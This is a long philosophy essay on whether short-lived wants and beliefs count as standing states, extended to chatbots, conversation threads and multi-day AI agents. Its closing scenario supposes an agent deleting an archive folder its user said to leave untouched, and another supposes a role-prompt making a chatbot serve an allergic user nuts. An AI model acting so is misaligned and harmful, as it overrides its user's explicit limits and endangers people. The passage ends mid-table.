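The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes standing from occurrent desires much as the engagement view does. Its example of a standing desire, for new skates, lasts two or three months, but its definition doesn't mention time. A desire can be occurrent even if the person acts on a different one, as when someone thinks longingly of bed while making breakfast. So if Priya's dry mouth made her hurry the conversation along, her want would be occurrent then, and standing again once she became absorbed in the call.

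Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, describes standing desires as lasting dispositions, including a disposition to have occurrent desires with a particular content. He refers readers to Alfred Mele's *Motivation and Agency* (2003) for the distinction. He contrasts a pregnant woman's sudden craving for strawberries, which she doesn't usually like, with a student's wish to graduate. The student still wants to graduate while she is asleep, because she is still disposed to have desires about it. The same reason applies to Priya during her call. Her want would fail to count as "lasting" only if ten minutes were too short, and Burdman gives no minimum.

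### Having a want and being ready to form one

Jo might want the chocolate again if she looked up from her phone, but this doesn't mean that she wanted it all along. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, distinguishes having an emotion from being disposed to acquire one. He would be terrified if brain-eating zombies attacked him, but he isn't afraid of that now. Likewise, an irritable person is disposed to become angry at trifles but may not be angry with anyone yet. Jo is easily tempted by chocolate, which is a disposition to form wants, but she doesn't want the bar while she reads her message.

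Priya's case is hard to judge because her body is short of water. If her original want had vanished when the phone rang, thirst could have produced another when her son spoke. If she asks him for the sparkling water she had in mind before the call, she has probably kept the original want, since tap water would relieve her thirst just as well. The problem seldom arises for beliefs, since people have no bodily need that regularly makes them believe the same thing again.

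Applied to desire, the occurrent-only view holds that a so-called standing desire is merely a disposition to generate real ones. Neither Priya nor Leon would then want anything while thinking about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that standing desires help to explain what people notice and feel. For example, a woman notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wants to know what tea is available. A defender of the occurrent-only view could say that whatever underlies the disposition explains this, but according to the entry, calling that underlying state a desire is closer to ordinary thinking.

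### Dormant and active emotions

Stout argues that a dormant emotion and an active one are the same state. A father who is angry with his son for crashing the car may be calmly feeding the cat, and later he may be jumping up and down on his hat. Many philosophers say that his anger is dispositional while he feeds the cat and that he has a separate, occurrent anger while he jumps. On Stout's view he has one anger throughout, and the jumping manifests it, just as a copper wire has the same conductivity whether or not current is flowing through it.

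The father might also be furious while keeping a calm face. Stout counts this anger as active even though its expression is blocked, and compares it to a car whose engine is racing while its bonnet is against a brick wall.

He objects to Bartlett's claim that occurrent states are processes. A person is in an active state when they are undergoing certain changes, but it doesn't follow that the state is those changes. The father's jumping reveals his anger, but nobody would say that the jumping is the anger.

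One difficulty is that some emotions start instantly, which seems to leave no time for a disposition to form first. If a snarling dog leaps out on a mountain path, the walker is terrified at once. Stout answers that a disposition can begin to manifest itself as soon as it exists. Closing the switch in a circuit with a battery and a bulb makes the circuit able to carry a current, and it carries one at the same moment. Opening the switch ends both. The ability and the current are still different, because a closed circuit with a flat battery could carry a current but doesn't.

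Jo's urge for chocolate is like the circuit with a good battery. It may have disposed her to pick up the bar for as long as she had it, but it was active the whole time. So a want can be a disposition without ever being a standing want, which must also be present at some time when it is idle. The walker's fear becomes a standing state if he calms down but is still afraid of the dog, and Stout thinks the same fear returns when he realises that he must go back past the dog.

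Stout extends his view to beliefs and desires and rejects Goldman's claim that a standing want affects action only by producing an occurrent one. If Stout is right, Priya can act on her want for water without it first producing a second want.

Stout also mentions in a footnote that dispositions are arguably somewhat robust, in that they persist unless something interferes. This is the closest he comes to requiring a state to last. It sets no minimum time, since something may interfere immediately. It also doesn't exclude Jo's urge if the buzzing phone counts as interference.

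### Persistence as a kind of strength

People judge wants by how long they last. If a man gives up the piano after two lessons, his teacher may say that he never really wanted to play. Such judgments seem to imply that a real want must last.

The teacher may only mean that the man's want was weak. Burdman argues that desires can be strong or weak in several ways, including how intensely a person feels them and how much they move her to act. For standing desires he adds persistence and recurrence. A persistent desire withstands discouragement as well as lasting over time, as when professional athletes keep wanting to win despite strict diets, hours of daily training and constant pressure. Recurrence is how often the standing desire gives rise to occurrent ones. A teenager who wants an electric guitar may think about it several times a day, comparing models and planning how to pay for one.

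A desire can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. Someone who wants a distant war to end may think of it constantly but feel no inclination to act, because she is sure nothing she does would help. Addictive cravings recur very often, though the individual cravings are not always intense.

A brief want is still a want. If persistence is a kind of strength, a brief want is weaker in that respect, just as a barely felt want is weaker in another. Leon's ambition is much more persistent than Priya's want for water, but on a hot afternoon her want may move her more than his ambition moves him.

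T. M. Scanlon's account of desire seems to give time a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person desires something, in one sense, if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention goes insistently to reasons for having it. A thought can't keep occurring in an instant, but Scanlon offers this condition only as sufficient for desire, so other desires need not meet it. The entry also suggests a version for standing desires, which requires only a disposition for her attention to keep being drawn to such reasons. She could have that disposition for a minute and lose it before any such thought occurred to her.

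### Intentions forgotten within seconds

An intention to do something later seems to need persistence more than a want does, since it is useless if it is gone when the time comes. Carruthers, in *The Will*, follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in saying that intentions tend to sustain themselves. They keep a person from considering alternatives and hold up to some degree against temptation. Psychologists often study them as prospective memory, or memory for things one means to do.

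Prospective memory can fail very quickly. In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (2003), Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues studied people who had to delay a simple action. A signal during one task reminded them of the action, but they had to wait 5, 15 or 40 seconds, until the task changed, before performing it. People forgot more often when they had to attend to a second task at the same time or were interrupted. Lengthening the wait mattered much less than these demands on attention.

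A person who fails to act on an intention may have kept it but not thought of it at the right moment, as Kate kept her belief about the queen while her mind was blank. In a case Mele discusses, Al notices a corkscrew while sweeping his kitchen and intends to put it in a drawer when he has finished. By the time he has put the broom away, he has forgotten what he meant to do, though he knows there was something. He looks round the room, and within a minute or two he remembers without having seen the corkscrew. Mele asks whether the intention persisted throughout.

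Al's goal arguably survived the interruption, because he recovered it from what he had retained. It may even have been partly active, since it helps explain why he stood in the kitchen trying to remember. If he had instead caught sight of the corkscrew and decided afresh, he would have formed a new goal, just as Ella would have acquired a new belief if her husband had told her about the plumber again.

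Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's *Memory for Goals* (2002) offers a mathematical model of how people return to suspended goals. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. In the model, a goal's own activation is:

> m = ln(n/√T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal from memory, T is the time since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Retrieving the goal raises its activation. If she stops retrieving it, its activation falls quickly at first and then more slowly, dropping by about 0.69 each time T quadruples. A cue associated with the goal, such as an open drawer, can also raise its activation. To regain control of behaviour, the goal must become more active than its strongest competitor.

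Suppose someone retrieves a goal four times in the first four seconds and then turns to something else. In the following table, which uses invented numbers, the competing goal has an activation of 0 and a cue adds 1.

| Time since forming the goal | Activation without a cue | Activation with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 16 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 64 seconds | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 256 seconds | −1.39 | −0.39 |

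After 64 seconds, the goal would beat its competitor only with a cue. After 256 seconds, it would lose even with that cue, though a stronger one could still restore it. The full model also includes random variation, so these comparisons show only which outcome is more likely. Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and often have to set one goal aside to pursue another.

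Nothing in the formula marks a time at which a goal ceases to exist. How long a person can still return to it depends on how often she has retrieved it, what competes with it and which cues she meets. This complicates reactivation, the weakest of the three survival requirements. A goal may return if she walks past the drawer and not if she stays in the garden. It would be odd to say that she has the intention only near the drawer, so a reasonable version of the requirement should allow for some helpful cues, though not for one that tells her the whole plan again. (Artificial agents can also drift from their goals during long tasks.)

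### Love and hope for one second

Some attitudes seem to need more than a moment. In section 583 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, "no matter what preceded or followed this second". He suggests that what is happening now has significance only in its surroundings.

His question is at least as much about those surroundings as about length. Suppose a football supporter watches a penalty in the last minute of a final. For the second the ball is in the air, she ardently hopes it will go in. Her hope makes sense because she has followed the team for years and knows what the goal would mean. If someone with no interest in football and no idea what was happening felt the same flutter in her chest for a second, it would not be the same hope. So a hope may last only a second if enough surrounds it.

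Love is different, because much of what surrounds a moment of love is more of the same love. Mole uses a distinction from metaphysics to explain the remark, in section 504 of *Zettel*, that people test love but not pain. Something endures if everything essential to it is present at each moment of its existence, and perdures if what is essential to it is spread over its earlier and later parts. On his reading, pain endures and love perdures, so at the first moment of love something essential to its being love has yet to happen.

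Wittgenstein says all emotions have a course, but Mole thinks we have to decide case by case which ones do. A feeling of joy on a sunny day might just go on for a while without developing, and so be more like a sensation. Enjoying a triumph may need its parts to come in a certain order. Ordinary hope also seems able to start at once. When a host says "I hope you'll come" and the guest asks how long he has been hoping that, Wittgenstein, as Mole reads him, can answer "for as long as I've been saying so".

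Mole's reading therefore supports a time requirement for some attitudes, but it doesn't extend to ordinary wants. As soon as Priya wants water, she is disposed to fetch it and to be annoyed if the bottle is empty. Her want is a want for water whatever she does in the next ten minutes. If she changed her mind after three seconds, nobody would conclude that she had never wanted water.

A lifelong ambition is closer to love, since whether it is lifelong depends partly on other years. A shorter want isn't lifelong, but it can still be a standing desire. If Leon had died a week after first wanting to sail round Britain, he would still have wanted to do it during that week, including on afternoons when he was thinking about school. Devotion to a cause may be a harder case, because it seems to consist partly in what someone gives up for it over time. Even then, it takes time because of what devotion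 is, not because it is a standing state.

### Sleepers and the right to life

Whether desires survive sleep also matters in the ethics of killing. In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley made the right to life depend on the desire to continue existing. He held, roughly, that others violate someone's right to something only if they deprive him of what he wants. This seems to imply that killing a person in dreamless sleep doesn't violate his right to life, because he isn't then aware of wanting anything.

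Tooley dealt with such cases by adding exceptions. On his view, someone's right to a thing can also be violated if he would want it now were he not temporarily unconscious, emotionally unbalanced or conditioned to want its absence. David Boonin, in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), argues more simply that desires can be dispositional as well as occurrent, and that a sleeping man needs no special exception because he still has his dispositional desire to go on living.

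Boonin's answer requires this one desire to survive sleep. The man must still want to live at three in the morning, when someone might kill him. Forming a new desire to live when he woke would not be enough, because a foetus may also come to want to live later, and Boonin doesn't think this alone gives it a right to life. So his answer depends on the difference between having a desire and being disposed to acquire one. If only occurrent desires are real, Boonin has to explain why the sleeper's disposition matters morally when the foetus's capacity to develop desires does not. He could point to what the sleeper has retained from his waking life.

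The answer allows for standing desires that can't survive sleep. Priya's want for sparkling water may be gone by morning, but she still had it during her call.

Critics have looked for cases in which a person's desires do not survive. Francis Beckwith describes a man in a temporary coma who has lost his memories and abilities and will have to relearn everything when he wakes. Killing him seems as wrong as killing an ordinary sleeper. If the injury has also destroyed whatever sustained his desire to live, Boonin can't use that desire to explain why killing him is wrong. Boonin could say that some basic desires remain in the man's brain, but a critic can change the example so that they don't. He could instead accept that the case differs morally from ordinary sleep, which many people would find hard to believe.

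Don Marquis avoids the problem by arguing, in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. The sleeper and the man in the coma both have such a future, whatever they want at the time. Marquis thinks the same is true of most foetuses, which is why Boonin needs the appeal to desire. But someone can reject Boonin's theory of the right to life and still agree with him that the sleeper wants to live.

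## Language-model states that end with the conversation

A person can have a standing belief or want that lasts only a few minutes. Someone might still deny that a language model can have one, for the following reason:

1. A standing state outlasts an episode.
2. Whatever a language model takes on during a conversation ends with the conversation.
3. So nothing that a language model takes on during a conversation is a standing state.

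The argument applies only to states that end with the conversation. A model that learned in training that Paris is the capital of France can give that answer in any conversation, so the argument doesn't apply to whatever state produces the answer.

### Two meanings of "episode"

The conclusion follows only if a conversation is an episode. "Episode" can mean either a continuous stretch during which a state is active or a whole encounter or run. The two senses are easy to confuse because machine-learning researchers often use the word in the second sense, for one complete attempt at a task.

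Step 1 is true in the first sense, because a state that ended whenever it stopped being active could never be idle. But a conversation can contain dozens of such episodes, and a state that ends with the conversation may have outlasted all but the last. Step 2 therefore gives no reason to deny that the state was standing.

In the second sense, step 1 is a much stronger claim, and human beliefs show that it is false. A woman on a train tells the man opposite that she is getting off at Crewe. They then talk about football for half an hour, but he would interrupt to warn her if he saw the sign for Crewe. After she gets off, he never thinks of it again and soon couldn't say where she went. He had a standing belief while they talked about football, even if he lost it as soon as they parted.

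The stronger claim would also make the required time depend on how long people happen to talk. A state acquired at the start of a five-hour conversation and lost at the end would fail, while one acquired in the last minute of a short conversation and lost two minutes later would pass.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between continuity and persistence. An agent has continuity if it remains the same agent during a single run, even a very short one, and persistence if it remains the same across separate runs. Perrier and Bennett think agency requires both. But an agent could have continuity without persistence, and could then have a state that is idle for part of a run and lost at the end.

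### A nut allergy and an hour of travel plans

At two o'clock Hanna tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts. For the next hour she asks about visas, trains and the weather in Vietnam. At three she asks for a cake recipe, and the chatbot gives her one without nuts.

The recipe alone doesn't show that the system had a standing state about Hanna's allergy at half past two. For that, the state must pass the same test as Omar's belief about his cup, meaning a request for a recipe at that moment would have produced one without nuts. Her message must also be the reason for leaving out nuts, since many cakes contain none anyway. The effect should extend beyond recipes, for instance to a warning about peanut sauce if she had mentioned her plans for dinner. Finally, the information must have been idle, making no difference to what the chatbot was saying about visas.

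Researchers could test this more directly than with a person, because they can copy a conversation. They could take the transcript as it stood at half past two, add a request for a cake recipe, and generate 100 replies. They could then delete Hanna's message about the allergy and generate another 100. If 1 of the first 100 recipes contained nuts and 35 of the second 100 did (the numbers are invented), the message made the difference. To check that the information was idle, they could repeat the comparison with a question about visas in place of the recipe request. If deleting the message made no difference to those replies, the information was idle.

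A model normally processes the whole transcript for each reply, so the words about the allergy produce some activity inside it even when the topic is visas. If Bartlett's account applies to machines, that activity might make the state occurrent while the model computes a reply. On the engagement view, the state is standing if the activity affects nothing else. The two views disagree about whether the state is occurrent or standing at half past two, and when the conversation ends doesn't affect that question.

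A rival explanation is that the system had no state about the allergy at half past two. It had only a text, which the model reread at three o'clock to work out what to do, as a forgetful cook might read a note on the fridge. The copying experiment can't rule this out, because the recipes would be the same on either explanation. Someone who thinks the state was standing has to show that the stored text and the model's disposition to use it are more than the means of forming a new state. Whether a state persists if a model recomputes it from text each time is a separate dispute.

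However, the rereading explanation doesn't support the argument from the end of the conversation. If it is correct, the chatbot would have no standing state about Hanna's allergy even if the conversation lasted ten years.

### What statelessness shows

Perrier and Bennett make the fullest case that language models lack the persistence of an ordinary agent. They argue that these models are stateless, meaning that they keep no record of one exchange when they process the next. A model won't recall an earlier preference or commitment unless someone supplies the earlier text again. Supplying it makes the replies more consistent but doesn't change the model, so any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or adds to that text. They make the same point about external memory, which they regard as just more text for the model to process.

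If Hanna's first message dropped out of the text, the next recipe might contain walnuts. That would show that the state depends on the text, but not that the state was absent while the text was there, just as the accountant's concussion didn't show that she had never believed her total.

Perrier and Bennett also stress that a model's replies vary at random and can change greatly with small changes of wording. This variation is a more serious problem for the claim that the chatbot believed Hanna was allergic. If 30 of the first 100 recipes had contained nuts, or if asking for a "bake" instead of a "cake" had led the chatbot to include almonds again, there would be reason to doubt that it had any belief about her allergy. But the doubt would be just as strong one second after her message as an hour later, so it doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

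They conclude that an agent's mental state is only something observers infer from the record of its outputs. An interpretationist, who thinks that having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that beliefs best explain, could accept much of this and deny that it is a criticism. An interpretationist judges such an inference by whether it makes good sense of the behaviour, and judges inferences about people the same way.

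### Stable dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, because these also require robust dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some evidence of such dispositions. An agent may break a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by the agent's beliefs about the code and its intentions.

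Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt. They call current agents "ephemeral" because each session starts from a blank slate, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.

Only the last reason concerns time, and it counts against a growing set of beliefs more than against any particular belief. The patient with dense amnesia who avoids a wet chair doesn't build up new beliefs from one visit to the next either. He still has many beliefs from before his illness, much as a model keeps what it learned in training. (Some systems also store notes between sessions.)

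Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as aiming at any one goal. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. A single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour, or each session might produce a separate agent. On the second view, if someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

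The second reply also weakens the point about blank slates. If each session has its own agent, that agent has no earlier sessions in which to form beliefs. Hanna's chatbot would then be an agent that began to exist when her conversation started and learned of her allergy early in its life.

In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a model would store its dispositional representations in its weights, the numbers fixed in training, while its occurrent ones would be activations, the temporary activity a prompt produces. The information about Hanna's allergy doesn't fit easily into either category. Her message doesn't change the weights, so the information isn't stored there. While the chatbot writes about visas, some activations may represent the allergy, but on the engagement view they aren't occurrent if they do nothing. The division leaves out states that a system acquires during a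 conversation and isn't yet using.

The same gap affects wants. If Hanna says at the start that the trip must cost less than £900, the limit may have no effect during ten minutes of questions about the weather and then rule out a hotel. An earlier version of the paper, by Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), lists whether language models have anything like enduring goals or values as an open question. Even if they don't, a system could have a goal for one afternoon, just as Priya wanted sparkling water for ten minutes.

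### Sentences in a memory stream

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue more confidently that language agents have beliefs and desires. These agents combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent's program records its observations as sentences in a "memory stream" and selects those that seem important or relevant, which the language model then uses to plan the agent's day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

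According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for such an agent's belief that p is its having a sentence with that content in its memory stream. A desire is similar, except that the sentence says that the agent desires something. They test this proposal against several theories:

- **Dispositions to act and think.** If belief and desire consist in these, the agent has both, because its stored sentences dispose it to act in ways that would tend to bring about a successful party.
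- **Interpretationism.** The agent again has both, since the goal of holding a party explains a long list of conversations that would otherwise have little in common.
- **Schwitzgebel's view.** He includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the agent can't be conscious, it is at best a borderline believer.

None of these theories sets a minimum time for the sentence to stay in the stream. If someone shut down Smallville an hour after an agent recorded that its neighbour liked jazz, the agent would have had the belief for that hour. The sentence might have stayed in the file for much of that hour while the program sent other sentences to the model, so the belief is a clearer example of an idle state than anything in Hanna's conversation.

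Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't extend the argument to ordinary chatbots, because they think a language model on its own can't form memories. A chatbot's transcript is like a memory stream in that it stores sentences that affect later replies. But it only records what Hanna and the chatbot wrote, and it has no separate place for beliefs and goals. So anyone who extends the argument to chatbots has to show that the transcript plays enough of the memory stream's role.

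*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary ways of talking give some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, though other evidence can defeat that reason. At half past two, Hanna might naturally say that the chatbot knows about her allergy. The next day, in a new conversation, she might say that it doesn't know any more. She would be assuming that the chatbot lost this knowledge when the first conversation ended, rather than that it never had it.

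### Conversation threads

Whether the chatbot's state lasts a long or short time relative to its subject's lifetime depends on what Hanna was talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and that this entity has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definitions at length. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief, and admits that quasi-beliefs require so little that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them.

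Chalmers rejects several other candidates before settling on the thread. The model is only a set of numbers, which can't compute anything until hardware runs it. A particular piece of hardware fails because it serves many users and a conversation can move from one machine to another. He also rejects a virtual copy of the model spread over several machines, because a provider can switch to a different model partway through a conversation without seeming to replace the speaker.

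A thread is a series of stretches of processing, each handling one step of the conversation. Each stretch receives the conversation so far from the one before it, which Chalmers compares to memory. Hanna's hour of questions about Vietnam would contain many stretches, and the text each one received would include her message about nuts.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports another of Chalmers's arguments, which compares the speaker to a shopping cart on a website. Many computers around the world may run the cart, but it is still a real virtual object that the customer can rely on. The comparison also applies to short-lived states, since a book is in the cart while the customer reads reviews of kettles, even if she empties the cart ten minutes later. A sceptic could reply that believing something takes more than holding a record, which is all a cart has to do.

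Congdon accepts much of this but doubts that quasi-beliefs are useful if a single prompt can reverse them. For example, a chatbot's apparent beliefs and values can change at once when a user tells it to act as a villain. If Hanna told the chatbot to play a careless chef and it then gave her a recipe with walnuts for her own dinner, that would be good evidence that it had no settled view about her safety. If it used walnuts only in the story and left them out of her real dinner, the quasi-belief would have survived the role-play. The role-play tests how easily a prompt can reverse the quasi-belief, not how long it lasts.

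### Characters as believers

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also locate the mind in the conversation. They argue that the believer is plausibly a character, such as the helpful assistant a model plays, and that this character emerges from exchanges between the user and one or more models. Their argument is conditional on a form of interpretationism taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has mental states if attributing them to it predicts what it will do efficiently, accurately and robustly, and does so better than describing its physical parts or design.

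Keeling and Street compare a chatbot's character with two characters that don't qualify as having beliefs and desires of their own. The first is Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man talks to in the film *Cast Away*. Attributing thoughts to Wilson doesn't help predict what the ball will do, because it moves only when something pushes it. The second is a queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing desires to the queen does help predict what she will say, but the player's own beliefs and desires explain this just as well. They also explain what happens when the player steps out of the role, so there is no need to posit a second mind. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character has no such player behind it, because several models may contribute to its replies and the models show no unified psychology of their own.

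They say that a character's states are cumulative. If a user tells the assistant off for being condescending and later catches it being condescending again, it may apologise profusely. Hanna's message about nuts could work the same way.

A critic could explain the recipe more simply by saying that the transcript mentions an allergy and the model produces text that fits it. Keeling and Street accept that this explanation may be enough for some conversations, such as one where a user says "You are a pirate" and gets a few stock phrases. It is less informative when the effects are varied. To predict that the chatbot would warn Hanna about peanut sauce and suggest telling the airline, the critic would have to work out which replies "fit", and the easiest way is to ask what someone who believed she was allergic would say.

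The philosopher Jonathan Birch, Keeling and Street's main opponent, thinks the persisting speaker is an illusion. On his view, each step of a conversation is a separate piece of processing, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and only the text connects them. He compares this to a doctor taking over a patient using a predecessor's notes. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions, so the second could continue the first one's psychology. They think continuity can survive even a change of model if the new model can represent the character faithfully. Birch's objection, like the rereading explanation, would apply to a conversation of any length.

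### How the subject affects the comparison

This table shows what happens to the state about Hanna's allergy on four views of whose state it is, assuming the transcript is deleted when the conversation ends.

| Subject | What happens when the conversation ends | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| The thread | The state ends with its subject | Someone dies while holding a belief |
| The character | The state ends with its subject, if an abrupt change of character hasn't ended it already | Someone dies, or a brain injury changes her personality first |
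| The model as a running service | The state ends and its subject continues | Someone forgets |
| The trained model alone | Nothing ends, because no new state began | Someone never hears the news, but would act on a note about it |

Lewis's condition that the basis of a disposition must be intrinsic helps to explain the last row. Hanna's message doesn't change the trained model, which was already disposed to produce recipes without nuts when given a transcript that mentions an allergy. The transcript is part of the stimulus if the subject is the model alone, but part of the basis if the subject is a thread that includes the transcript. In the second case, the subject did change at two o'clock. The rereading explanation is therefore strongest when the subject is the trained model. When the subject is the thread, the harder question is whether something made partly of stored text can believe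 anything.

If the subject is the model as a running service, it has a state about Hanna for about an hour, alongside the states fixed in training. People also hold brief beliefs alongside lasting ones. A man who has believed for fifty years that Paris is the capital of France may believe for half a minute that the lift is on the third floor.

The state is unusual because it is available only within Hanna's conversation. The man can use his belief about the lift whatever he is doing and whoever he is talking to, but what Hanna said can't affect any of the thousands of other conversations the service may be handling at half past two. This might be a good reason to say that the thread believes she is allergic and the service doesn't. But this limit concerns how widely the information is available at one moment, and it would still apply if her conversation lasted for years.

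The thread is most like someone who dies, such as Tomas, who heard about the bridge at nine and died five minutes later. Hanna's thread, too, could have gone on longer if she had kept typing. Even a regular early end wouldn't prevent a state from being a belief, so it doesn't matter that Tomas's death was bad luck while a chatbot's states normally end with the conversation. Imagine intelligent insects whose adult lives last a single afternoon. One learns where the water is and then spends an hour building a nest. If it would fly straight to the water on becoming thirsty, it has the belief while it builds, even though no insect of its kind has ever kept a belief until the next day.

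Tomas also had many beliefs that were decades old, whereas a thread has existed only since its conversation began. This difference doesn't affect his belief about the bridge, which would have led him to give his wife the same advice whatever his older beliefs had been.

### The reopened conversation

Closing a conversation doesn't always destroy it. Suppose Hanna closes the window on 3 March and no computer processes the conversation for a month. On 3 April she reopens it from her list of past conversations and asks for a birthday cake recipe, and the model gives her one without nuts.

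This makes the second step of the original argument less clear. If a conversation ends when the user leaves, the basis for the nut-free recipe outlasted the conversation. If it ends only when someone deletes the text, Hanna's conversation hadn't ended, and neither have many others that nobody will ever reopen.

If a conversation stops in March and resumes in April, the processing in both months belongs to the same thread on Chalmers's definition, because the April processing receives the earlier conversation as its context. The definition sets no limit on the gap. It also doesn't settle whether the thread exists during the gap, since a thread is made up only of the stretches of processing. Similarly, chess players who adjourn for the night continue the same game the next day, though it is hard to say whether a game was going on while they were away.

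Keeling and Street hold that a character that has not yet appeared in any conversation is only a potential mind. Hanna's chatbot is different because its character had already appeared in March. Keeling and Street could say that the character continued to exist, like a person in dreamless sleep, or that it stopped existing and then resumed. If the provider had replaced the model in the meantime, their answer would depend on whether the new model could continue the character faithfully.

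According to the rereading explanation, the model forms a new state in April from the old text. But the same explanation applies to the minute on 3 March when Hanna went to put the kettle on and no computer was processing her conversation. A longer gap doesn't make it more likely that the state in April is new.

Hanna might instead have copied the old transcript into a new conversation. Pasting the transcript looks like telling the chatbot again, as Ella's husband told her again about the plumber, while reopening the conversation looks more like recovering an old belief. Yet the model could receive the same text in both cases. Someone who thinks the thread is the subject could say that pasting continues the thread too, in which case Hanna could give it two continuations by pasting the transcript into two windows. They could instead say that only the provider's stored copy belongs to the subject,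 and that Hanna's copy is outside it, like a diary that someone else keeps.

None of these answers changes what was true at half past two on 3 March. If Hanna had asked for a recipe at that moment, the chatbot would have given her one without nuts, whether she later reopened the conversation in April or deleted it that evening. If the state had to survive the month to count as standing, her decision in April would determine whether the chatbot had a standing state in March, while it was telling her about visas.

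## Million-token contexts and agent sessions that run for days

Hanna's conversation with the chatbot lasted an hour. Language models can now take in far longer texts, and agents can work on one task for days, so these systems may seem more likely to have standing states than her chatbot was.

Suppose Marek runs a small company. On Monday morning he asks an agent to move the customer records to a new database and to leave the archive folder unchanged, because the auditors will compare it with their own copy. The agent spends the rest of Monday on the login page. It waits overnight for Marek to approve a payment, fills its context window on Wednesday, and starts a new session on Thursday from its saved notes. On Thursday afternoon the disk is nearly full, and the agent looks for files to delete.

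Whether the archive is safe depends on what happened to Marek's remark during the long stretch of work on the login page, during the overnight pause, when the context window filled up, and when the new session began.

### Tokens, hours of speech and hours of work

By the spring of 2026, several leading models could take in about a million tokens at once. *CypherTurn* (2026), which tests how well models turn a user's questions into database queries, lists context windows of about that size for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three companies have since released newer models.

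A token of ordinary English prose averages about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need about 83 hours to say them.

| Tokens | Words | Time needed to say them |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,000 | 40 minutes |
| 32,000 | 24,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 128,000 | 96,000 | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 83 hours 20 minutes |

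Both rates are rough. At 200 words a minute, a million tokens would take about 63 hours to read. Code and many languages other than English need more tokens per word.

The conversion roughly shows how much conversation fits in a context window, but it is a poor guide to how long an agent runs. An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens in minutes when reading a large program, and may add none while waiting two days for an answer.

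Developers have reported sessions of more than a day. Anthropic said in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. Two months later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests, using compaction to continue across several context windows. Both models are now out of date.

The time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measure how long a task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model runs. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task in forty minutes. The horizon also doesn't determine how much text the model produces. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, noted that agents had begun to solve problems that take a human expert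 an hour, and that the models produced millions of tokens in doing so. That is more than a person could say aloud in three days.

### A long stretch of other text

By Monday evening, Marek's remark is still in the agent's context window, followed by several hundred pages about the login page, but the model may have become worse at using the remark.

Researchers used to test whether models could find information in a long text by hiding one sentence in it and asking about it. A model can often pass by looking for words that the question and the sentence share. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removed this shortcut. In one example, the hidden sentence mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the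 13 models scored at most half of their short-text scores. Even GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. All these models are now outdated, but the test design is still useful.

If Marek asked "Which folder must you leave unchanged?", the agent could find the answer by matching words. But when the disk fills up on Thursday, the warning doesn't mention an archive or an auditor. If the agent believes that the folder must stay unchanged, that belief should guide its response to the warning too. Omar's belief about his cup passed a similar test.

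Later work has used the same test on small models that anyone can download. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives these scores for two of them:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no shared words | 36.7% | 17.2% |
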